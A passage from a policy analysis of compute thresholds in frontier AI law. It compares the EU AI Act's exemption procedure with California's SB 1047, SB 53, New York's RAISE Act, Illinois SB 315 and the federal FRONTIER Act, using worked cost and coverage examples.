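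The screening formulas given earlier imply how sure a regulator should be that a model is harmless before exempting it. If the harm that duties would prevent is nine times the cost of needless duties, the regulator should exempt a model only if the probability that it is dangerous is at most 10%. The developer should therefore have to make the regulator at least 90% sure that the model is harmless. If the harm is 99 times the cost, the figure rises to 99%. A demanding standard of proof suits severe harms, although it keeps some harmless models under duties.

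### From 10^25 operations to a decision

The EU's legal test is about capability. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text, a general-purpose model is in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute serves as evidence of them. (The Commission can also place a model in the category by its own decision, even below the threshold.)

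The Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain its purpose, connect capability to risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, systemic risk is presumed directly from the threshold. A developer can therefore challenge the presumption by arguing either that its model lacks such capabilities or that the model has them but poses no systemic risk.

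The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section files its two-week notice through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under *Article 52*, in the Commission's online text, the developer may present its arguments for exemption "with its notification". Its evidence is weakest at that point, because training will take about 84 days and the developer has only forecasts until training ends.

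If the Commission intends to reject the developer's arguments, it first sends the developer a draft decision and hears its reply. The developer may also see the file, except for confidential material. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, but Article 52 sets no deadline for making it.

The duties start when the model meets the legal condition and apply while the Commission decides. At a steady pace, the run would pass 10^25 operations after about 23 days. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the developer, but the developer can't recover what it has already spent on complying. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties still apply from when the model met the condition, so a developer that stopped complying while it waited would have been in breach during that time.

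After an acceptance, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information it gave was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It may also designate the model later on other grounds.

A developer whose model crossed the threshold and whose arguments for exemption failed has no express right to request reassessment. Article 52 gives that right only for models that the Commission itself designated, at the earliest after six months and with new reasons. The lack of this right matters because the standard of comparison is "the most advanced models", and a model that matched the leaders in 2025 may be unremarkable in 2027.

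### What the Commission accepts as evidence

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe what a developer should submit and how officials will weigh it.

| Argument or evidence | The Commission's position |
|---|---|
| Benchmark results, achieved or forecast | The developer should include them |
| Architecture, size, data, training techniques, expected tool use, and context length (how much text the model can handle at once) | It strongly advises developers to include them |
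| Compute only slightly above 10^25 | It takes into account how far the model exceeds the threshold |
| Safeguards, in place or planned | Not a ground for exemption |
| The model can do only a narrow set of tasks | The model is not general-purpose, so the systemic-risk rules don't apply at all |

Officials can use the technical details as a partial check on the gaming of evaluations discussed earlier. If a model has the data, tools and context length of a leading system, the developer needs to explain why it forecasts mediocre results.

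The Commission rejects arguments based on safeguards because the model still poses the risks that the safeguards are supposed to control. Accepting these arguments would also create a practical problem, because a developer exempted for its good safeguards would no longer have a legal duty to keep them.

That leaves little room for the second argument the Act allows a developer to make, that a model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The Commission gives no example of such a characteristic when it explains this provision.

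The standard of proof is also unsettled. Article 52 puts the burden on the developer to "demonstrate" that its model poses no systemic risk. The test in the guidelines is whether the developer's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of high-impact capabilities. This could be easier to meet, because a developer can call a presumption into question without disproving it, though "manifestly" suggests that borderline cases will fail. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

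### Attempts to rebut, and the changes of 2026

It is unclear whether any developer has tried to rebut the presumption, or with what result. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but even a complete list would not help much, because it would omit both exempted models and models whose developers had never notified the Commission.

Developers had limited reason to contest their status at first, because the European Commission couldn't enforce the duties until August 2, 2026. The Commission states that most of the relevant providers have signed the voluntary Code of Practice and are applying it. That suggests most chose to comply, although signatories can still seek an exemption. Developers now have more reason to contest their status. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first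 requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

The exemption procedure did not change when the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the law's main changes, such as later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people, and none of them concerns the procedure. The Commission's online text of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus amended, and Articles 51 and 52 have no such marks.

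The threshold has not moved either, despite pressure to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, he adds, supported a revision together with "a rebuttal mechanism". Article 52 already contains one, so perhaps they wanted a faster or clearer procedure.

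The Commission's priorities for 2026 include a review of the threshold (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April the Commission still had not committed to an update, and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

The exemption matters more when the threshold is outdated. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If 40 models exceed the threshold and only 15 are among the most advanced, the other 25 have a good case for exemption. But Article 52 allows exemptions only "exceptionally". The Commission would have to treat most of the models above the threshold as exceptions, raise the threshold,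 or keep duties on models that don't meet the Act's definition. Raising the threshold would be much less work than deciding 25 cases.

### California's self-certified exemption

The first version of SB 1047, by contrast, let the developer itself make a "positive safety determination" about its model. This became a "limited duty exemption" in an April draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

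California's test was absolute, unlike the EU's relative one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June 2024 analysis of the bill, reproduces the definition, which required the developer to have "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and allow for modifications after training.

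A hazardous capability was the ability to enable grave harm that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The listed harms included mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it.

*Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, an online guide to the bill, describes another, simpler route. A model qualified if its developer expected it to score lower on benchmarks than an existing model that was exempt or outside the law, and to have no greater capabilities. The developer then certified, under penalty of perjury, why the model qualified. No official had to approve the exemption. After that, the developer had to watch for signs that its judgment had been wrong.

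Perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, so an honest mistake was not a crime. A developer that had misjudged its model in good faith had 30 days to report the error. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* says that opponents got the meaning of perjury wrong, and that they also wrongly claimed developers had to guarantee that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe. The bill required "reasonable assurance", which is a much lower standard than a guarantee.

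### Why California removed it

The Assembly committee proposed abolishing the exemption in June 2024, partly because developers would assess a model before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22" because a developer couldn't train a model until it had decided whether the model qualified, but had to test the trained model to find out. The Chamber concluded that the bill would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether.

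The complaint about timing has merit, but its conclusion doesn't follow, because a developer that couldn't certify its model could still train it if it met the bill's requirements. According to the California Legislature's summary, these requirements applied until the model was exempt and included the ability to shut it down promptly. The developer could comply at first and seek the exemption once it had test results. In addition, the benchmark route required only a comparison with existing models.

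The committee also made a more fundamental argument, that because the bill assumed models above a certain compute threshold are inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. On this view, a model's compute is itself the reason for regulating it, rather than evidence that it may be dangerous. After the change, the bill required every developer of a covered model to set up a governance programme and perform basic risk assessments.

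*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a forum post, argues that removing the exemption made the bill more expensive without making anyone safer. That would be true if developers never exempted a dangerous model. But some would have done so through optimism or weak testing, and the amendment would have restored protection against those models. Nobody knows how many there would have been, because California never tried the exemption.

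### The two designs compared

| Design choice | EU AI Act | Early SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer has to show | The model falls short of the most advanced ones, or poses no systemic risk for another reason | The model has no hazardous capability and is not close to one, or is no more capable than an existing exempt or non-covered model |
| When | With the notification, often before training | Before training, or later if the developer complies in the meantime |
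| Duties in the meantime | All of them, until the Commission accepts | None if the developer certifies before training, apart from watching for errors |
| Who decides | The Commission | The developer |
| Who loses if doubt remains | The developer | In practice the state, which has to prove that the certificate was wrong |
| Effect of later changes | The developer notifies again after a substantial change | The developer has to allow for modifications in advance and report errors within 30 days |

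Under California's design, the developer still needed good grounds for claiming an exemption. But once the developer had signed, the state would have had to find and prove any mistake with less information than the developer had. The same "assurance" wording therefore protects the public less when nobody checks the developer's claim beforehand.

Comparing a model with the most advanced ones could exempt a dangerous model, a problem that California's main test avoids. If a new model could give expert help with a biological weapon but several rivals were far more capable overall, its developer could argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models. The model would be no less dangerous, so the Commission would have to refuse the exemption anyway or use its power to designate the model. California's benchmark route had a similar problem, since one wrongly exempted model could have become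 the standard for exempting others.

The two laws also handle modifications differently. An EU exemption lasts as long as the facts it was based on remain true, which suits developers who keep improving a model but relies on them to recognise a "substantial" change. California's bill made the original developer responsible for what others might do to its model. By the time of the committee's analysis, the bill treated a modified model as new only if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original training compute, so the original developer remained responsible for smaller changes.

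### A translation model under both procedures

A hypothetical company trains a model to translate between 200 languages, using 2 × 10^26 operations. That is 20 times the EU's threshold and twice California's. At the chip price quoted earlier, the training costs about $140 million, enough to meet the cost condition added to SB 1047 by June.

In Europe, the first question is whether the model is general-purpose. A model that can only translate is outside the systemic-risk rules, like the speech transcriber mentioned earlier, however much compute was used to train it. The company doesn't have to notify anyone, and no official checks in advance whether it has classified the model correctly.

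But a company that wants good translations would probably train on a broad collection of text, and the model may then also answer questions and write code. If the company decides that the model isn't general-purpose and the Commission later disagrees, the company may be fined for failing to notify. A cautious company would notify the Commission and argue that the model isn't general-purpose and that, even if it is, its reasoning and coding lag far behind those of the leading models. The large amount of compute would count against the company's case. While the Commission considered these arguments, the company would have to evaluate the model, secure it and report serious incidents.

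California's bill would have covered the model even if its purpose was narrow, because the definition of a covered model had no condition about generality. The company would have needed the exemption, but could have granted it to itself by certification. The certificate would have been easy to justify for a model that could only translate, but for one with broad knowledge, the company would have had to consider whether an expert could fine-tune it to give chemistry advice. It could have avoided that question by predicting that the model would be no more capable than an existing one that was exempt or below the threshold. With the exemption, the company could have started training without building a shutdown capability or meeting the other duties.

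The two procedures give the same result if the model is narrow. If it isn't narrow but turns out to be harmless, the European company spends months meeting unnecessary duties, while the Californian company has almost none. If it turns out to be dangerous, Europe has protections during training and California doesn't.

A legislator could combine the two by waiving the paperwork for a developer that certifies, before training, that its model should be exempt, but still requiring it to protect the model from theft until somebody has tested it. Protecting the model would cost the translation company much less than meeting the full set of duties.

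### When the proof costs as much as compliance

An exemption saves a developer the cost of the European duties other than evaluations, even if proving that its model is exempt takes the same evaluations as complying would. Whether those savings justify an application depends on how soon the Commission decides, by the same break-even reasoning used earlier for objections.

Suppose the duties cost $5 million a year, the model stays on the market for two years, and preparing the legal case costs $1 million. These figures are invented.

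| When the Commission accepts | Savings | Chance of success at which applying breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of release | $10 million | 10% |
| Six months later | $7.5 million | 13% |
| Eighteen months later | $2.5 million | 40% |

If the decision takes 22 months, applying loses money even if success is certain, so a slow decision can make the exemption worthless even when proof is cheap. The savings are also smaller if much of the spending comes early. If the company spends $6 million of the $10 million before release, on securing the training run and on the first round of tests, even a decision on release day saves only $4 million, and the chance of success needed to break even rises to 25%.

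Suppose the application also needs $4 million of evaluations. If the developer has to run them anyway while it waits, they add nothing to the cost of applying. If the duties were suspended during the application, the developer would run the evaluations only to support its case. Applying would then cost $5 million, and with $10 million at stake, it would be worthwhile only with at least an even chance of success. So the overlap between proof and compliance matters less in the EU than critics might expect, because the developer already has to pay for the evidence to meet its interim duties. The overlap would have mattered more in California to a developer that wanted to certify before training and couldn't use the benchmark route.

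Proof is also harder for some models than for others. A developer whose model is far less capable than the leading ones can show this with ordinary benchmarks, which it would run anyway. A developer whose model is close to them needs extensive tests and may still leave the Commission in doubt. The objection is therefore strongest for models that a regulator has little reason to exempt. The exception is a model that matches the leading ones in something harmless, such as proving theorems, but contains almost no information about weapons or hacking. Its developer would have to rely on the "specific characteristics" argument, for which the Commission has given no example.

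## Why do US laws pair compute with a money test?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no procedure for a developer to argue that its model is harmless. Legislators instead spared some developers the heavier duties by adding a dollar threshold to the compute threshold. This is simpler because a company only has to check its accounts, not prove anything about its model.

### "And", "or" and the price of chips

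A law can join a compute test and a cost test with "and" or with "or". Suppose 20 models exceed 10^26 operations, 15 cost more than $100 million to train, and 12 do both. A compute test alone would cover 20 models. Adding the cost test with "and" narrows the group to 12, while adding it with "or" widens it to 23.

Several American texts set the money test at $100 million, which is close to the price of 10^26 operations. Which threshold a model reaches first therefore depends on the price of chips. At the optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour quoted earlier, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. At $3 an hour, it buys about 8.6 × 10^25. If a law joins the two tests with "and", a model is covered only once it passes the higher threshold, while with "or" passing the lower one is enough.

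When a law covers only models that exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, the effective compute threshold rises as chips get cheaper, even if legislators don't change the law. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, $100 million will buy about 2.9 × 10^26 operations in two years and 5.7 × 10^26 in four. This keeps the number of covered models down, but it can also defeat the law's purpose, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires. At the rate of progress used earlier, the effective threshold in two years would be about 18 times the compute then needed for an ability that takes 10^26 operations today.

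Most of the American texts join the compute and money tests with "and", but Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, uses "or". This bill, which is separate from the state's enacted SB 315, defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 operations or costs more than $100 million in compute. Developers might want the bill to cover them. If they publish a safety protocol, follow it and publish a report on the model, they can't be held liable for mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. Using "or" makes this protection available to more companies.

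### Cost, revenue and development spending

Training cost is roughly the number of operations multiplied by a price, so, like compute, it measures the scale of a single run. It mainly adds an adjustment for cheaper chips. It also depends on accounting rules, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some proposed rules, such as ignoring repeated computation and discarded branches of a run, would let developers hide much of their work. Under such a rule, a developer that spends $130 million, including $40 million on branches it later discards, could report $90 million and escape a $100 million test.

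A company's revenue indicates whether it can bear the duties but gives no information about its models. Caputo (2025) describes the reasoning for such a focus as placing the burden on the large companies that can best carry it and keeping it away from users. A revenue test could also address an objection from the investor David Sacks, who said in October that a draft federal bill with a compute line of 10^25 would sweep in start-ups, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. Revenue is also easier to verify, because accountants and auditors already establish it, whereas regulators mostly have to take a developer's word for its compute.

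Development spending measures the scale of the developer's whole research effort, including salaries, experiments and failed runs. A laboratory funded by investors can spend huge sums on development and have hardly any revenue, so it can meet a spending test but not a revenue test.

### From SB 1047 to the three state laws

California's SB 1047 originally used only a compute threshold. Critics pointed out that compute would get cheaper and that the bill would come to cover far more than frontier models. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the legislature added the $100 million cost test in response. The final bill had a single tier, so a model had to meet both thresholds to be covered at all. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

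New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, used a cost test in two definitions. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and, as the National Law Review reports, its compute cost more than $100 million. A "large developer" had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. The threshold for distilled models was lower, at $5 million of compute according to JD Supra. At the rental price above, that buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the usual threshold. But a company that made only distilled models at $5 million each would have needed more than 20 of them to count as a large developer.

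SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, moved the money test from the model to the company. Compute alone makes a model a frontier model and its developer a frontier developer. According to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same owner.

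| Duty under SB 53 | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the state | The same |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | No regular report | Regular summaries to the state |
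| Safety framework | None | Write it, publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Statements about catastrophic risk | Must not be materially false or misleading | The same, and also for statements about following the framework |

Most of the difference comes from the framework. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), it has to describe how a large developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, reviews them before release or extensive internal use, involves third parties, and protects unreleased models from theft. California doesn't prescribe what these practices should be. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls the smaller developers' report "high-level" and notes that the bill sets no particular standard for either group's disclosures.

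When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law and removed its $100 million tests and its clause on distilled models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that both laws now use the same two numbers.

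This change both widened and narrowed the act. A model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations and $84 million to train was outside the original act but is a frontier model under the amended one. A start-up that spends $140 million on one training run would have been a large developer under the original act but now has only the lighter duties.

New York's revenue test also determines who can be fined. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the million-dollar fines described earlier apply when "a large frontier developer" breaks the rules. A smaller frontier developer must also publish its report and disclose incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention it. Unless the attorney general finds another legal basis, the smaller developer's compliance depends largely on its goodwill.

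Illinois copied both numbers in SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It was the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. It describes the three laws together as a national standard in practice.

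| Text | Compute | Money | What the money test decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Whether the bill applies at all |
| RAISE Act as passed | More than 10^26 | Cost above $100 million for the model, and above $100 million in total for the developer; $5 million for distilled models | Whether the act applies at all |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year | Whether the heavier duties apply |

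Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers worry companies will stay just under 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid the $500 million revenue line. The incentive to avoid the revenue line is probably small. Suppose the heavier duties cost $3 million a year and a company keeps 20% of its revenue as profit. The duties then cost as much as the company earns on $15 million of sales, so only a company with revenue between $500 million and $515 million would gain by selling less. Few fast-growing AI companies would stay in that range for long. The compute line matters more to a rich company, because keeping every model below it avoids both the light and the heavy duties.

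The revenue test also takes effect late. A company that earns its first $2 billion between January and November 2027 doesn't count as large until January 2028, although it could afford a safety team long before then.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes the two thresholds as clear and narrow for now, but says the definition of a frontier model could be better. Changing that definition requires a new statute. An earlier version of SB 53 would have given the attorney general the power to make rules, but the final version only lets the state's Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

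### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would replace these tests. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, which counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but ties its two upper tiers mainly to development spending. The dollar amounts cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
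|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Framework, annual compliance audit, registration, summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

Developers in each tier of the federal bill also have the duties of the tiers below. The large tier's revenue test averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the states' figure, while its spending test averages about $333 million a year. A laboratory with $60 million of revenue and $2 billion of spending over three years would be large under the federal bill but not under the state laws. A profitable company with $600 million of annual revenue that had spent $700 million on AI would be large only under the state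 laws. But the bill still requires a developer to meet both money tests, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion before selling anything would have only the lightest duties.

Development spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. The total is recalculated every month, so the spending test can cover a fast-growing laboratory sooner than a test based on last year's revenue would. A new laboratory spending $500 million a month would reach $1 billion in two months and $10 billion in 20 months. If it then stopped spending, its total would stay above $1 billion for nearly three years.

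Read literally, the federal bill's definition of an affiliate might leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, because it mentions only control "through an intermediary". The state laws count companies under "direct or indirect" control. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this gap, but a company's lawyers could use it.

A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would review the figures at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. If cheap training runs became dangerous, the official could report on it, but only Congress could lower the figures. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

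None of this is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

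### Four developers under five tests

Four hypothetical developers illustrate how much the choice of money test matters. Each has trained one general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, at the rental price used above.

| Developer | Compute | Cost of the run | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $210 million | $8 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion |
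| Start-up with one huge run | 2 × 10^26 | $140 million | $20 million | $30 million | $400 million |
| Subsidiary of a large group | 1.2 × 10^26 | $84 million | $5 million (group: $40 billion) | $10 million (group: $115 billion) | $90 million (group: $3 billion) |
| University in New York | 1.5 × 10^26 | $105 million | $6 billion | $17 billion | $300 million |

| Developer | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | FRONTIER Act |
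|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory | Covered | Covered | Large | Large | Very large |
| Start-up | Covered | Covered | Lighter tier | Lighter tier | Lighter tier |
| Subsidiary | Not covered | Not covered | Large | Large | Large, if its group counts |
| University | Covered | Exempt | Large | Exempt | Lighter tier |

Illinois's definitions give the same results as California's. Only the rich laboratory has heavy duties under every test. The older texts also place them on the start-up, because they measure what it spent on its training run. The newer texts measure revenue instead and count that of the subsidiary's whole group, so they cover the subsidiary but not the start-up.

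SB 53 counts gross revenue from any source, so California's test includes the university's income from sources such as tuition, hospitals and research grants, which would make up most of its $6 billion. Counting that income looks odd unless the revenue test is meant to show who can bear the duties. In that case it makes sense, because the university can pay for a safety framework more easily than the start-up can. New York exempts the university, but only if it is an accredited institution in the state, and only to the extent that it does academic research. A university that sold access to its model would probably lose the exemption for that activity. New York's act also exempts the Empire AI consortium, the state's shared research computing project.

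The table's entries would be the same even if the start-up's model could help someone build a biological weapon and the rich laboratory's model couldn't.

### Should the law look at firms instead of models?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to drop the compute number, which Ball had already criticised in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. They think a training total is a bad proxy and will be increasingly hard to calculate, though they don't object to proxies in general. Failed runs have to restart from an earlier checkpoint, so should the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning while people use it, does all of that use count as training? If a covered model designs a more efficient architecture, is a small model built on it also covered? Lawmakers could answer each question, but different states might answer differently.

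One proposal would cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plan to in the current one. Legislators can follow the spending of five to ten American firms more easily than changes in training methods, and the list of leading firms changes more slowly than the list of leading models. American law already regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions, because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug law, by contrast, starts with the individual drug, which doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

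They also point to risks that don't lie in any single model. A company might let a rival state steal an important training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. A powerful agent with no knowledge of biology could work with a weaker model that has that knowledge. A law that regulates companies could require them to manage all these risks, which a law that regulates models would struggle to address.

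This argument supports duties on firms better than it supports a spending trigger. A law can use compute to select a company and then regulate the company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this combination as a sensible intermediate step, and SB 53 comes close to it, since its framework covers internal governance and the company's own use of its models. But the state laws only partly regulate the company as a whole. The framework applies to the developer's frontier models, so it doesn't cover a large developer's most capable model if training took 9 × 10^25 operations. This gap matters because some of the leading Claude models of 2026 needed no more than 10^26.

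A spending test is also hard to define. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, the research has to aim at models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company with several AI projects would have to decide which of them fit that description and how to divide its engineers' salaries among them. It might also spread the spending over several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in corporate, bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and that evasion would be obvious with so few firms. Treating related companies as one works if one company controls the others, but it helps less with a start-up that gets its money and chips from a technology giant that doesn't control it.

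The more serious reply is that a high spending threshold misses lean developers. At the prices used here, a company could train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations for $350 million, spend another $400 million on staff and experiments, and remain below $1 billion. Every compute threshold in this section would catch that model. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier and that they have no very good answer for that case, but they argue that the leading firms would still need their own rules. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a similar acknowledgment that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. LawAI prefers combining compute with other measures to using a test based on the developer.

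Both sides have good reason not to rely on one number. A compute test covers a lean developer with one enormous training run, but it can miss a rich company that gets its results from many smaller runs, which a spending test would cover. To cover both, a law would have to apply to any developer that meets either test. The laws and the federal bill require both tests for their heavier tiers, so a developer that misses either one avoids those tiers.

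Which companies to cover is also unsettled in California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, lists it among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, an idea that comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check what they say. *Trust but Verify* adds that the law should not be the last word on governing advanced AI.

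If the aim of disclosure is to gather evidence, the case for exempting poorer companies is weak, because regulators might learn more from a start-up with an unusual training method than from a fifth large laboratory. The case for exempting them from an annual audit is stronger. SB 53 roughly follows this division, although it requires smaller developers to disclose only basic facts about a model, not the results of any risk assessment. Some people who worked on the Carnegie report now work for companies with an interest in these rules. Cuéllar, a co-author, has moved to Anthropic, and Ball, who sat on the report's advisory group, has moved to OpenAI.

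### A narrower deciding test

Adding a money test doesn't make compute a first filter, because the second step is also a numerical threshold, applied to the company, rather than a review of the model. Under the state laws, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, before there is a finished model to review.

In the earlier screening example, the high threshold flagged 15 models, 5 of them dangerous. Suppose large developers make 10 of the 15, and a developer's wealth is unrelated to whether its models are dangerous. On average, the heavier duties then apply to 3.3 dangerous models and 6.7 harmless ones, so a third are dangerous, the same share as before the money test. By contrast, the review in that example picked out 4.5 dangerous models and only 0.5 harmless ones.

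A developer's wealth may be related to how dangerous its models are, since richer companies tend to have more users and can run more copies of a model internally. If large developers made 4.5 of the 5 dangerous models, the dangerous share of models under heavy duties would rise to 45%. The money test would then identify some of the dangerous models, though much less well than a review would. Nobody has measured this relationship, but the main argument for the revenue test doesn't depend on it, because sparing a small company an expensive duty can be reasonable even if its model is as risky as any other.

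Two parts of these laws resemble a filter. First, the lighter tier mostly produces information, as a filter's first stage should, but no state official can use that information to move a dangerous model's developer into the heavier tier. Second, large developers have to adjust their safeguards to the results of their own assessments, so a judgement about risk affects what they do, though not which tier they are in.

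The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model, whatever the company's revenue or spending, after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Compute is a filter for that power, because crossing 10^26 operations makes a model eligible for an order, but an official must then make a finding about the model itself. For audits, frameworks and registration, the bill relies on fixed numbers, as the states do.

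## What is the case for letting a number decide by itself?

A compute threshold that settles a developer's duties without further review will misclassify some models. Lawmakers may still prefer it if the review would be unreliable, or if two distrustful parties each need to see whether the other is keeping a promise.

### When nobody can agree on the evaluation

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, had a high level of access when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Two weeks later another METR team, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving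 rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

A law that makes duties depend on such evidence invites a dispute over every model. In the worked example, 5 of the 15 models above the high threshold were dangerous, and the review recognised 90% of dangerous models. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as imposing duties needlessly, the screening formulas given earlier imply that the number should decide alone only when more than 46% of the models above it are dangerous. Here only a third are, so the review is worth having. If the review recognises only half of the dangerous models, that limit falls to about 16%, and the law does better to impose duties on all 15. The needless duties then amount to a loss of 10 units, whereas the weak review would lead to a loss of about 24, nearly all from dangerous models that it cleared.

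A ban on training can't rely on an evaluation, since it applies before there is a finished model to test. A fixed number also means that no official decides individual cases, so a company has no one to persuade. Lobbying shifts to the choice of the number, as it did when France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold, but any change a company wins applies to all companies.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *How to pace the US frontier*, although their ideal is a limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors. They admit that such assessments are subjective, and so more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government than simpler limits are. They would start with cruder rules, which they think the US government could impose with almost no preparation. One option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at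 least nine months earlier. To apply that rule, an auditor needs records of when each model finished training and which models the researchers used.

### A promise that rivals can check

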